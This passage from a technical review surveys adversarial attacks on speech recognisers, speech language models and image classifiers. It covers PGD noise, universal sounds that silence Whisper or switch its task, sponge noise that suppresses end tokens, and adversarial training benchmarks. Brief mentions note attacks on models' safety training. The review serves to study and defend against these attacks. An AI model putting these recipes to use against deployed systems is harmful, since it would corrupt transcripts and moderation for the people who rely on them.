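LSTMs were not safer than Transformers against every attack. When Olivier and Raj switched to untargeted PGD, the LSTMs made more errors, which they found hard to explain. PGD also did less damage to encoder-decoders than to encoders alone. They suggested this may be because encoder-decoders are deeper, and depth can obscure the gradient, so the attack fails to find a damaging perturbation even though one exists. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which works better under such conditions, still succeeded against the Transformer encoder-decoder every time.

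The comparison also included an attack that does not use the model. It removes the weakest frequencies from a recording, on the theory that recognisers depend on them more than people do. It had little effect on any of the seven models until the distortion passed 20 dB, by which point people could easily hear it. The other attacks did damage at low noise levels because their noise was computed against a particular model.

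### Canary and Parakeet

Newer recognisers have since overtaken Whisper on clean speech. In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) tested several of them, including NVIDIA's Parakeet and Canary. At the time, Canary led the public ranking that Srivastav and colleagues describe. Most of the benchmark's 114 disturbances are natural or accidental, such as echo, music and changes of speed. The adversarial ones are a universal perturbation and noise tailored to each recording with PGD.

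Shah and colleagues measured how many percentage points each model's WER rose above its WER on clean speech. They ran both attacks at 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB and averaged the results. At 10 dB the noise has about 32% of the speech's amplitude and is plainly audible. The averages therefore include perturbations that are not small, and they are not comparable with the Whisper results above. The table shows the increases for audiobooks from LibriSpeech and TED talks from TEDLIUM.

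| Recogniser | Clean WER, average | Tailored noise, audiobooks | Tailored noise, talks | Tailored noise, reported average | Universal noise, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9% | – | – | +69.1 | +10.9 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0% | +61.7 | – | +61.7 | +14.8 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 6.0% | – | – | +71.2 | +8.4 |
| Wav2Vec2 large, self-trained | 7.7% | +58.0 | +24.0 | +41.0 | +7.0 |
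| Whisper medium | 7.9% | +51.9 | +61.3 | +56.6 | +3.7 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | +43.6 | +63.6 | +53.6 | +6.2 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4% | +54.4 | +19.1 | +36.8 | +13.9 |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | +96.7 | +80.3 | +88.5 | +2.7 |
| Wav2Vec2 large | 9.7% | +44.3 | +17.9 | +31.1 | +16.6 |

The three most accurate models on clean speech, Canary and the two Parakeets, lost 62 to 71 points to tailored noise, and only Whisper base lost more. Shah and colleagues describe Canary and Parakeet as highly vulnerable to this attack and the Wav2Vec2 models as the most robust. But the Wav2Vec2 models lead only because of their results on the talks. On the audiobooks, Wav2Vec2 large lost 44.3 points, slightly more than Whisper large-v2, which lost 43.6. Canary's average covers only the audiobooks, where the self-trained Wav2Vec2 model did almost as badly.

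No model in the table did well on everything, and the models ranked very differently under universal noise than under tailored noise. Wav2Vec2 large had the smallest rise under tailored noise and the largest under universal noise, while Whisper base went from worst to best. The order changed again for ordinary disturbances, where Whisper large-v2 performed best and the Wav2Vec2 models performed badly with accents, echo and people talking at parties.

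Across the benchmark, larger models tended to lose less accuracy under attack, and the amount of training data made little difference. This agrees with what Olivier and Raj found for Whisper. More accurate models also tended to lose slightly less, but this relationship was much weaker for adversarial noise than for ordinary disturbances. Models generally did worse on Spanish than on English. Under tailored noise, Whisper large-v2 lost 65 points on Spanish audiobooks, and Canary lost 84, although its WER on the clean recordings was only 3.2%.

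### Untargeted tests from 2026

In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) used PGD to attack the base versions of Whisper and Wav2Vec2 on 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech test-clean, compared with Olivier and Raj's 75. As a control, they added random noise with the same limit on each audio sample. They scaled every recording to a peak of 1, so a limit of 0.001 is a thousandth of the peak. The quality column gives scores from PESQ, software that predicts how listeners would rate the attacked Whisper recordings. An unaltered recording scores 4.64.

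| Limit on each sample | Estimated quality | Whisper, random noise | Whisper, PGD | Wav2Vec2, random noise | Wav2Vec2, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 4.64 | 5.25% | 5.25% | 3.94% | 3.94% |
| 0.0001 | 4.63 | 5.28% | 6.75% | 3.89% | 5.77% |
| 0.001 | 4.12 | 5.21% | 38.46% | 3.89% | 10.06% |
| 0.005 | 2.85 | 5.51% | 76.78% | 4.02% | 17.38% |
| 0.01 | 2.16 | 5.60% | 82.09% | 4.43% | 23.23% |
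| 0.02 | 1.59 | 6.14% | 95.52% | 5.23% | 34.12% |

At a limit of 0.001, random noise had no measurable effect on Whisper, while PGD raised its WER to 38.46% with only a modest loss in estimated quality. The strength of the noise alone therefore does not explain the errors. At a limit of 0.0001, the attack added only about two points to either model's error, so perturbations can be too small to matter.

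Wav2Vec2 did much better than Whisper at every limit, in line with Shah and colleagues' ranking, but the targeted attacks cast doubt on that ranking. When an attack makes a model transcribe a recording as an unrelated sentence, nearly every word is wrong, so every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one. Olivier and Raj obtained such transcripts from Wav2Vec2 base in all 100 attempts, with noise at about 35 dB. When Prescott and colleagues let PGD add enough noise to lower the estimated quality to 1.6, Wav2Vec2 still got about two thirds of the words right. The two studies used different kinds of limits, but the most likely explanation is that PGD fails to find existing perturbations that would ruin Wav2Vec2's transcripts.

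One possible reason is the CTC loss, because a single impossible letter can make the whole correct transcript improbable. PGD can therefore drive the loss very high by corrupting one word and leaving the rest alone. In an encoder-decoder such as Whisper, by contrast, errors spread from one word to the next. If this is right, part of Wav2Vec2's apparent robustness comes from how the attack measures progress. It would also help to explain why Shah and colleagues found encoder-only CTC models more robust than encoder-decoders. Olivier and Raj's PGD results showed the opposite, and their comparison was cleaner because they tested the same encoder with and without a decoder.

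The search method also mattered in a test of Whisper small in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The model's WER was 4.75% on clean LibriSpeech recordings, 61% under plain PGD, and 78 and 79% under two related methods that smooth the gradient from one step to the next. The paper mainly presents a different attack, which resynthesises the speech from altered features. This produces a new recording instead of adding a little noise to the old one, so it falls outside the definition of a small perturbation.

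### Targeted tests from 2026

Olivier and Raj's 17 recordings left much uncertainty about targeted attacks on Whisper. Pizarro and colleagues reduced it by attacking 100 recordings from LibriSpeech test-clean, each with its own randomly drawn target sentence, for 4,000 steps. They tested Whisper and three other kinds of recogniser: a Wav2Vec2-based encoder, a recurrent encoder-decoder and a Transformer encoder-decoder. They trained each of these on LibriSpeech in three versions that use different number formats for their calculations, one with 32 bits per number and two with 16.

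Whisper had a word error rate of about 2% on clean audio in all three formats. Carlini and Wagner's attack made it produce the exact target in 100 of 100 attempts for two of the formats and in 92 of 100 for the third. The 95% confidence interval for 100 successes in 100 attempts starts at about 96%. The other three recognisers produced the exact target in 99 or 100 of 100 attempts, and the attack that hides noise under the speech did equally well. Pizarro and colleagues tested only the Wav2Vec2-based and recurrent models on German recordings from Common Voice, and the success rate there was 97 to 100%.

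The noise was not always small. Pizarro and colleagues report a segmental SNR of 26 to 32 dB for Whisper under Carlini and Wagner's attack, but only 13 to 17 dB for the recurrent model, which fits the 2022 finding that recurrent networks need louder noise. Segmental SNR averages the ratio of speech to noise over short frames, so these figures are not directly comparable with those above. All these success rates also depend on the attacker knowing the model's number format. Many of the perturbations stopped working when Pizarro and colleagues ran a model in a different format from the one used for the attack, which they propose as a defence.

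### Noise for words that nobody has spoken yet

All the tailored attacks so far start from a finished recording. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, tried to attack speech while it is still in progress. In their strongest test, the attacker hears only the first second. A recogniser transcribes that second, and a language model, Llama 3 8B, predicts the words likely to follow. A small neural network then uses the sound and the text to generate three seconds of noise to cover the next part of the speech. The researchers trained this network beforehand using the gradients of the recogniser under attack, so the attacker still needs white-box access but no longer has to run a search for each recording.

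Wav2Vec2 Large had a word error rate (WER) of about 2% on LibriSpeech test-clean. The attack raised this to 35.63% with noise at 20 dB, while white noise of the same strength changed the WER by no more than 0.2 points. The attack left words outside the three-second window untouched, but the WER still counts them, so the error rate inside the window was higher than 35.63%. However, a listener would probably notice noise at 20 dB.

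The headline figure assumes that the noise is ready the instant the attacker stops listening. Xie and colleagues report that the whole process takes 0.6 seconds on average. When they added a delay of half a second, the WER was 16.26%, and with a delay of one second it was 18.89%. These figures are more realistic for a live attack and are still eight or nine times the clean error.

Whether the attack works because it predicts the speaker's words is less clear. With the half-second delay, a version of the network given only the sound did better than the full one, with a WER of 19.57%. With no delay, replacing the prediction with the recogniser's own transcript of the coming words lowered the WER from 35.63% to 23.53%, which is odd if knowing the words helps the attack. The WER also falls and then rises again as the delay grows, which suggests that some of the differences are due to chance in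 training.

Xie and colleagues stress that their attack beat PGD, which reached only 17.01% even though it had the whole recording. This is stronger evidence of PGD's weakness than of their attack's strength. An attacker with the whole recording could choose any noise that the network produces, so that attacker's best perturbation must be at least as damaging. PGD evidently fell well short of it, as it seems to have done in Prescott and colleagues' test of the base model.

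The same method worked on HuBERT-Large, another recogniser with self-supervised pretraining. With no delay, it raised the model's WER from about 2% to between 15 and 25%. Xie and colleagues tested Whisper small only with noise computed for other models, and its WER stayed close to the clean one. That result concerns transfer and does not show that Whisper would withstand a white-box version of the attack.

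### Leading recognisers outside these tests

None of these studies tested Cohere Transcribe, Canary Qwen 2.5B or Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which are among the most accurate systems in the March 2026 ranking. They didn't test Audio8's ARK-ASR-3B either. The Canary in Shah and colleagues' benchmark is an earlier model. Canary Qwen joins a speech encoder to a general-purpose language model, a design that none of the studies tested. A strong language model could make isolated wrong words rarer because it gives more weight to context. It could also turn a disturbed signal into a fluent sentence that nobody spoke, which readers would find harder to notice than gibberish.

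These systems are probably vulnerable too. They are neural networks with differentiable encoders, and PGD requires only a differentiable encoder and access to the weights. Canary 1B, with a clean WER of 1.7% on LibriSpeech, was about as accurate on audiobooks as Canary Qwen, and it lost 62 points under tailored noise. But this is an inference from related models, and the size of the effect could differ a good deal, as it does between Whisper tiny and Whisper large.

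## Can an attack silence a speech model or change its task?

The attacks on Whisper described so far changed the words in its transcripts. Whisper's vocabulary also contains tokens that are not words, such as those that end the transcript or set the language and task. An attacker who reproduces the effect of one of these tokens can empty a transcript or turn it into a translation without choosing its words.

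### Tokens that control the output

The software that runs Whisper starts the decoder with a short fixed sequence of tokens. One marks the start of the transcript, one gives the language, and one sets the task, which is either transcription or translation into English. The English-only models need only the start token. The decoder then adds one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability at each step, and stops when it selects the end token.

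An attacker can silence Whisper by making it output the end token first, which leaves the transcript empty. The loss to minimise is therefore −log P(first token = end token). The attacker has to get only this one token right, rather than every token of a chosen sentence. The goal is also the same for every recording, so it suits a universal attack. The opposite attack keeps the end token improbable, so that the model goes on writing until it reaches a length limit.

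The task token is different because the operator supplies it and the attacker cannot change it. But the output also depends on the recording, and the right sound in it may outweigh the operator's setting.

### One sound that silences Whisper

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, computed a 0.64-second sound (10,240 samples) to place before any speech. They put it before recordings from LibriSpeech and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the end token the most likely first token. After each step, they clipped every sample to at most 0.02, or 2% of the maximum amplitude. They used 2,864 recordings to compute the sound and 2,939 others to test it.

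They computed a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium. The sounds silenced the models on 97.8% (multilingual medium) to 99.7% (English-only tiny) of the test recordings. Without the attack, the transcripts averaged about 18 words. A random sound in the same position had no effect. Computing a sound on an A100 processor took from half an hour for the tiny models to about eight hours for the medium ones. They did not attack Whisper large.

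The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For Whisper's multilingual medium model, the recordings that the sound failed to silence had transcripts of 43 words without the attack, compared with 17 for the others, and the attack still cut them to 25. The test recordings averaged only about six seconds. Whisper processes audio in 30-second chunks, so an attacker would probably have to repeat the sound in every chunk to silence a long recording.

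The sounds also worked well on other kinds of English speech, silencing every model at least 92% of the time on TED talks, BBC broadcasts and short sentences read by volunteers. They were much less effective when Raina and colleagues set the multilingual models to translate foreign speech into English. They still silenced the tiny model on at least 94% of recordings in each of four languages, but they silenced the medium model on only 10.5% of the French recordings and 50.7% of the German ones. Because the test changed both the language and the task, it doesn't show which change weakened the attack.

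Sounds computed for one model size had a 0% success rate at silencing another in all six pairings tested, from tiny to each larger model and from medium to each smaller one. A single sound computed against four English-only models at once silenced tiny on 95% of recordings and medium on 98%, but never silenced base or small. Raina and colleagues attribute this to the end token having no sound in real speech. Every model learns to link the token for "zoo" to much the same sound, but the end token has no such link, so each model may represent it differently.

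### Is an added sound a small perturbation?

The sound leaves the speech itself unchanged, so a listener will understand every word. In that sense it fits the definition of an adversarial perturbation better than some noise that overlaps with speech. But it is not especially faint. Its limit of 0.02 is four times the larger of the two limits that Olivier and Raj used on Whisper. If all 10,240 samples are at the limit, the sound has an L2 norm of 0.02 × √10,240, or about 2. Ten seconds of speech with a root mean square amplitude of 0.05 have an L2 norm of 20, so the SNR for the whole recording is about 20 dB, well below the 30 to 40 dB usually called imperceptible.

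Even this figure makes the noise seem quieter than it is, because it averages the noise over ten seconds in which it is mostly absent. While the noise plays, it can have 40% of the amplitude of the speech that follows, and there is no speech to mask it. Raina and colleagues expect it to sound like static. They call it imperceptible because it is short and weaker than typical speech in a spectrogram, rather than on the basis of a listening test. Most people would probably notice a burst of static more than half a second long, though they might mistake it for a bad connection.

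This sound is more convenient for an attacker than the noise that Xie and colleagues generated for unfinished speech. Their noise depended on a guess about the upcoming words, but this sound needs no information about the speech. A person could add the sound to a recording to get abusive speech past automatic moderation, or to keep an eavesdropper's software from transcribing a private call. However, an empty transcript of an audible recording is easy to detect, so an operator could check for one and send the recording to a second recogniser.

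### Quieter and shorter sounds

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tested how far an attacker could reduce the sound. They also tried an easier goal, partial suppression, which raises the average probability of the end token over the first few positions in the transcript rather than at the first position alone. The model may then output a few words before it stops. They used recordings of TED talks and two small English-only models. The table gives the share of transcripts that were completely empty.

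| Limit on each sample | Length | Small, full suppression | Small, partial | Tiny, full suppression | Tiny, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.64 s | 95.4% | – | 100% | – |
| 0.005 | 0.64 s | 97.9% | 4.0% | 100% | 96.4% |
| 0.0025 | 0.64 s | 9.4% | 0% | 74.2% | 43.2% |
| 0.00125 | 0.64 s | 0% | 0% | 4.1% | 8.8% |
| 0.005 | 0.4 s | 94.8% | 0% | 80.4% | 97.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.3 s | 69.1% | 0% | 37.6% | 87.6% |
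| 0.005 | 0.2 s | 4.0% | 0% | 21.6% | 6.2% |

For these models, the attacker could reduce the amplitude limit from 0.02 to 0.005 without making the attack less effective. That makes the sound 12 dB quieter and raises the SNR in the ten-second example to about 32 dB. Halving the limit to 0.0025 almost eliminated the effect on the small model. Sounds shorter than 0.4 seconds were also much less effective.

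Wong and Shen conclude that partial suppression allows a less audible attack. Their data support this only for short sounds on the tiny model, where 0.3 seconds of sound emptied 87.6% of transcripts with partial suppression and 37.6% with full suppression. Counting empty transcripts is a harsh test of a method that permits a few words, but the average transcript lengths don't support the broader conclusion either. At a limit of 0.0025, partial suppression left the tiny model's transcripts more than twice as long as full suppression did. Partial suppression barely worked on the small model, where they say the optimisation had not converged.

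Their evidence for an even quieter sound is a word error rate of 97% for the tiny model at a limit of 0.00125. That figure is hard to believe because the same transcripts kept about nine tenths of their normal length and most of their overlap with the correct text. Most of the results also come from a single run.

They then tested a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, as a countermeasure. Audio sampled 16,000 times a second contains frequencies up to 8 kHz. Removing those above roughly 7 kHz reduced the share of silenced recordings from 100% to 35% and hardly affected the WER on recordings without the attack. A 7.5 kHz cut-off gave almost no protection. A 5 kHz cut-off gave less protection than the 7 kHz one, which is odd and may be due to chance. They tested the filter only against full suppression of the tiny model, using a sound computed without the filter. An attacker who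 knew about the filter could include it in the optimisation, which is a problem for defences in general. Mu-law compression, a method used in telephony, gave no protection.

### From transcription to translation

Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, used a similar sound to override the task token. They first ran Whisper medium in translation mode on French recordings and saved the English text. Next, they set the model to transcribe and computed one sound that made the saved translations as likely as possible. They tested the sound on other French recordings, with three combinations of loudness and length. BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

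| Whisper's setting | Limit on each sample | Length of sound | Output in English | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | No attack | – | 0% | 0.4 |
| Transcribe | 0.02 | 0.64 s | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Transcribe | 0.2 | 0.64 s | 62.4% | 11.0 |
| Transcribe | 2.0 | 5.12 s | 98.2% | 17.5 |
| Translate | No attack | – | 100% | 17.4 |

The strongest version of the attack made Whisper translate almost everything, and as well as it does in translation mode. This version limited the sound's amplitude to 2.0, which is no limit because a waveform normally runs from −1 to 1. The attacker can therefore play five seconds of noise at full volume before the speech, which is not a small perturbation. The version with the same loudness and length as the muting sound switched the task for about 43% of recordings, so a modest sound can change the task, but much less reliably than it can silence the model.

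For almost every recording, Whisper produced either an English translation or an ordinary French transcript, not a mixture of the two. A stronger sound increased the share of recordings that it translated. The language-confusion attack, by contrast, often produced a nonsensical mixture.

With the strongest limits, Raina and Gales also got English output for at least 95% of German, Russian and Korean speech, but the translations were worse than Whisper's normal ones. Some began with invented text. In the Russian test, 167 translations contained the opening "however, it is clear that", compared with one when Whisper translated without the attack.

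### Speech language models

Speech language models, like Canary Qwen, join a speech encoder to a large language model. They follow a written instruction about the recording or answer a spoken question directly. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked two such models, Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, by placing sounds before the speech.

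Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech were harder to silence than Whisper. A 0.64-second sound never silenced Qwen2-Audio, though it raised the WER from 5.2% to 14.1%. A 3.2-second sound silenced Qwen2-Audio on 99.9% of recordings. A sound of that length silenced Granite-Speech on 98.5% of recordings when the decoder always took the most likely token, but on only 46% with beam search, whose default settings favoured longer outputs.

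The sound for Qwen2-Audio also worked with instructions that the researchers had not used to compute it. When asked for the speaker's gender instead of a transcript, the model remained silent on 97% of the LibriSpeech recordings. Another sound made it transcribe English speech when instructed to translate it into French. The WER of these transcripts was 6.3%, close to the 5.2% it achieves when asked for a transcript.

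Ma and colleagues also computed sounds that silenced the model mainly for one group of speakers. One silenced it on 92% of recordings of women and 15% of recordings of men. Another silenced it on 93% of Chinese recordings and none of the English ones, though the WER for English rose from 5.6% to 14.9%. An operator who tested the system only with the less affected group could miss such an attack. Researchers have also tested whether audio perturbations can overcome the training that makes speech language models refuse harmful requests.

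### Answers that do not end

Delaying the end token wastes computing time, because the decoder runs once for each token. *SlothSpeech* (Haque, Shah and colleagues, 2023) does this by adding noise to the speech itself. Under the attack, Speech2Text, an encoder-decoder model, generated tokens up to its limit of 1,001 and took 40 times as long as usual. Whisper was much more resistant. On LibriSpeech, its output grew from 23 tokens to 43 and its running time from 0.38 to 0.64 seconds. Recognisers that use CTC without a decoder network are not vulnerable to this attack, because the number of symbols they compute does not depend on an end token.

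Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Never Stop Speaking*, extended the idea to three open speech language models. They used 200 steps of PGD to compute separate noise for each recording, and added it only where somebody was speaking. The main term in their loss penalises the end token, with more weight on later steps. Another raises the expected length of the answer, which they calculate from the probability pₜ that the model stops at step t:

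E[length] = Σ over t of [ t · pₜ · (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₜ₋₁) ].

If the chance of stopping at each step is 1%, the expected length is 100 tokens, and if it is 0.1%, 1,000 tokens. Two further terms make other tokens more likely and keep the encoder's representation of the speech close to the original. An attack counted as a success if the answer reached a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Average length, clean | Average length, attacked | Success, end-token penalty alone | Success, full attack |
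|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-Audio (1.5B) | 198 tokens | 942 tokens | 79% | 87% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat (8B) | 214 tokens | 920 tokens | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen2-Audio (7B) | 187 tokens | 913 tokens | 80% | 83% |

Random noise barely changed the output lengths. Most of the effect comes from suppressing the end token, since a simple penalty on it succeeds about 80% of the time. When the researchers removed only the end-token term from their own method, success on Fun-Audio-Chat fell from 84% to 12%. The attacked models still answered the question, then filled much of the remaining output with silence.

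The noise was extremely faint. It changed no sample by more than 0.0001, which gives an SNR of at least 54 dB for speech with a root mean square amplitude of 0.05. At the same nominal limit, Prescott and colleagues' untargeted attack added less than two percentage points to Whisper's WER. The models differ, but the comparison suggests that it is easier to disrupt when a model stops transcribing than which words it transcribes.

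The extra load on the operator's system is limited, however. An answer of 1,024 tokens is about five times the normal length, but peak memory use rose by only about 8 to 21%. An operator can also cap answers at a shorter length. The researchers stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens, so their results don't show how long the models would have continued.

A perturbation this faint is also easy to disrupt. Cheng and colleagues added random noise to the perturbed recordings and found that the attack still worked with small amounts, but gradually lost its effect as the noise approached the strength of the perturbation. MP3 compression also weakened it. Background noise 40 dB below the speech, which is quiet for a real room, would be about five times as strong as the perturbation. The attack therefore mainly threatens services that accept audio files, and is much less of a threat to devices that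 pick up speech through a microphone.

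## Do accurate image classifiers fail in the same way?

An image classifier gives a picture a probability for each label, such as "cat" or "ostrich", on a fixed list. Researchers have studied attacks and defences for image classifiers longer than for speech recognisers, and they have agreed on standard tests. Their results show that image classifiers are also vulnerable to small perturbations. They also show how much years of work on defences have reduced that vulnerability.

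### The first attacks on images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a network give an image x a wrong label l. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, they minimised

c · ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l),

the same kind of trade-off that Carlini and Wagner later used on speech. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. One network was AlexNet, whose success in the 2012 ImageNet contest had made neural networks the usual method for labelling photographs. The average change over 64 images was 0.0065, well under 1% of a pixel's range. In the examples they published, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich".

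Random noise caused far fewer errors than noise computed to fool the classifier. A small network that read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection misread 1.64% of new images. Computed noise with an average size of 0.058 made it misread every training image. Random noise almost twice as strong as the computed noise caused no errors on those images, and random noise five times as strong caused errors on 5% of them.

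*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which perturbs an input in a single step. Carlini and Wagner later found this method too weak for targeted attacks on speech, but it worked on images of digits. When each pixel could change by at most 0.25, which leaves the digits legible, a more accurate network misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers.

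Goodfellow and colleagues then trained the network on a mixture of clean and attacked images, computing new attacks as the weights changed. Its error under attack fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error between 86 and 90%, because random noise rarely points in a direction that raises the error. The 17.9% figure is for the one-step attack used in training, and the method later proved less effective against stronger attacks.

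### Do more accurate classifiers need less noise?

AlexNet chose the correct label, out of 1,000, for 56.9% of ImageNet's test photographs. By 2017, a network called NASNet had reached 82.7%. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested whether such gains had made classifiers easier to fool. They attacked 18 of them with full access to the gradients and a random target label for each image. Their best attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time on every model, so they compared the models by the smallest noise that worked. For the classifiers that were most robust for their level of accuracy, they fitted the formula

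largest change to any pixel = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(classification error).

The formula gives the noise needed as 0.038 for AlexNet, which has an error of 43.1%, and 0.011 for NASNet, which has an error of 17.3%. Halving the error lowers the noise needed by about 0.02.

Su and colleagues conclude that more accurate classifiers are generally less robust, but the formula is weak evidence for a general law. They fitted it only to the six of 18 models with the best available trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Lower accuracy did not guarantee robustness, as a small MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy was among the easiest to fool. Robustness depended more on a network's design than on its size, since large and small networks from the same family tended to be about equally robust.

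The formula also fails for newer classifiers, which have reached 91% accuracy. It predicts that fooling a classifier with about 88% accuracy would take no noise, and that fooling a more accurate one would take a negative amount. It is safer to conclude from Su and colleagues' data that higher accuracy did not protect any of the 18 models, and that the most accurate one needed less noise than AlexNet.

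### Training on the worst case

The one-step training of 2014 had a serious flaw. Mądry and colleagues found that with large perturbations, a network could learn to recognise the narrow set of images that the one-step attack produced, yet have no resistance to PGD. Their solution was to use PGD itself during training. This is the standard form of adversarial training, and it approximates their formula for a robust model, with its inner maximization and outer minimization. In the inner part of each training step, the program holds the weights θ fixed and runs PGD from a random start to find a damaging perturbation δ* for each image x with label y. In the outer part, it holds δ* fixed and updates the weights to lower the loss L on the perturbed image:

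θ ← θ − η · (gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with respect to θ),

where η is a small step size. The program then repeats the search, because the new weights may have a different weak point.

Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, so an update that helps against δ* might make another perturbation more damaging. Danskin's theorem guarantees that a small enough update still lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and δ* is truly the worst perturbation. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss under attack fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

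They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as "cat", "ship" and "truck". Attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 (a limit of 8/255). With ordinary training, their larger network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly. With adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% of images under a 20-step attack. It scored 56.1% under the one-step attack, so testing with only that attack would have overestimated its robustness by about ten percentage points.

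Adversarial training also needed large networks. Small networks could learn the clean images, but when they also had to learn the attacked ones, they sometimes gave every image the same label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a ten-step inner search makes each training step take about nine times as much computation.

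### The best defended classifiers

RobustBench, a public ranking, compares defended classifiers under fixed limits on perturbation size. Its standard test is AutoAttack, an ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks. If someone finds a stronger attack on a particular model, the ranking also records the lower score. The table compares the best robust models with the most accurate ordinary classifiers, as listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The limit is stricter for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have ten and 100 classes respectively.

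| Collection and limit | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy | Best robust model, clean accuracy | Best robust model, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 99.50% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 96.08% | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has risen by 28 points since Mądry and colleagues' result, and clean accuracy has risen too. But the best defended model still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images under attack. It also makes about 12 times as many errors on clean images as the best ordinary model.

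The ImageNet figure of 62.12% may be slightly too high, because it comes from AutoAttack alone. The model uses MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse seemed to raise the leading model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. RobustBench now gives 73.10%, because an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the modification, lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did. On CIFAR-100, a similar attack lowered a MeanSparse model's robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%.

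*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites two other complaints about AutoAttack, that its perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. But in the paper's own tests, AutoAttack and simpler gradient attacks led to the same conclusions about nearly every training method and network design.

The table's gap in clean accuracy overstates how much the defence reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have newer designs and, in some cases, much more training data. Bunzel therefore compared robust models with ordinary ones of exactly the same design where he could find a published score. On average, the robust models were less accurate by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100 at a limit of 8/255, and by 8.5 on ImageNet. One robust ImageNet model was 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but the ordinary models' scores came from an older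 training recipe.

### Is there a ceiling?

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether larger networks and more training data would solve the problem. CIFAR-10 is too small for such a test, so they used other networks to generate up to 100 million artificial images for the experiments. They adversarially trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, and fitted the loss to a formula. For training images of ideal quality, it is

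loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. More parameters shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but E remains however large N and D become. Lower-quality artificial images raise E. The researchers used the formula to choose better combinations of network size and data, and one result was the 73.71% model that leads the CIFAR-10 ranking.

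Even with ideal images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use would need 3,000 years to do this. Their best model took over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extends the trend to almost a billion times more computation, and it is based on only one family of networks. It is better evidence that scaling current methods is impractical than that the ceiling is exactly 90%.

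The researchers then checked whether people could recognise the images that fooled the model. Under AutoAttack, the model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled these images and got about 64% right on average. If people recognised all the other images, their accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4, tested in the same way, would score 85.31%.

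Some of the errors, then, can hardly be blamed on the model. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the noise had hidden the original object or made it look like a different one. When they excluded these images, the model's robust accuracy rose to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Noise within the 8/255 limit can therefore change what a person sees, at least in very small photographs.

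But the noise was designed to fool the network, so 90.46% does not measure how well people withstand attacks. The figure is also an average for three people who knew the research. Noise computed against a different network might leave more or fewer images recognisable, so the agreement with the formula could be partly a coincidence.

Progress on this test has since been slow. The 2024 model still ranked first in an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench table. Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 in the ranking, so researchers may have shifted their interest elsewhere, and the table could be missing recent improvements.

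### Models that describe pictures

Vision-language models join an image encoder to a large language model and answer questions about pictures. They are the visual counterparts of speech language models such as Qwen2-Audio. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reviews earlier attacks on them, including one that fully controlled the captions with pixel changes of at most 1/255. Another earlier study attacked several open models with PGD and found that neither a larger language model nor a higher image resolution improved robustness. Apparently, the language model could not correct the encoder's errors.

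Such models were still easy to disturb in 2026 tests. *VisInject* (2026) combined two existing methods to compute universal perturbations, and compared four open models' answers to clean and altered images in 6,615 pairs. The attack changed every Transformer-based model's answers in at least 99% of pairs, but rarely produced the content the attacker wanted. Earlier studies reported success rates of 60 to 80% for universal attacks on the safety training of small open models. *VisInject* argues that counting any changed answer as a success exaggerates the attacker's control.

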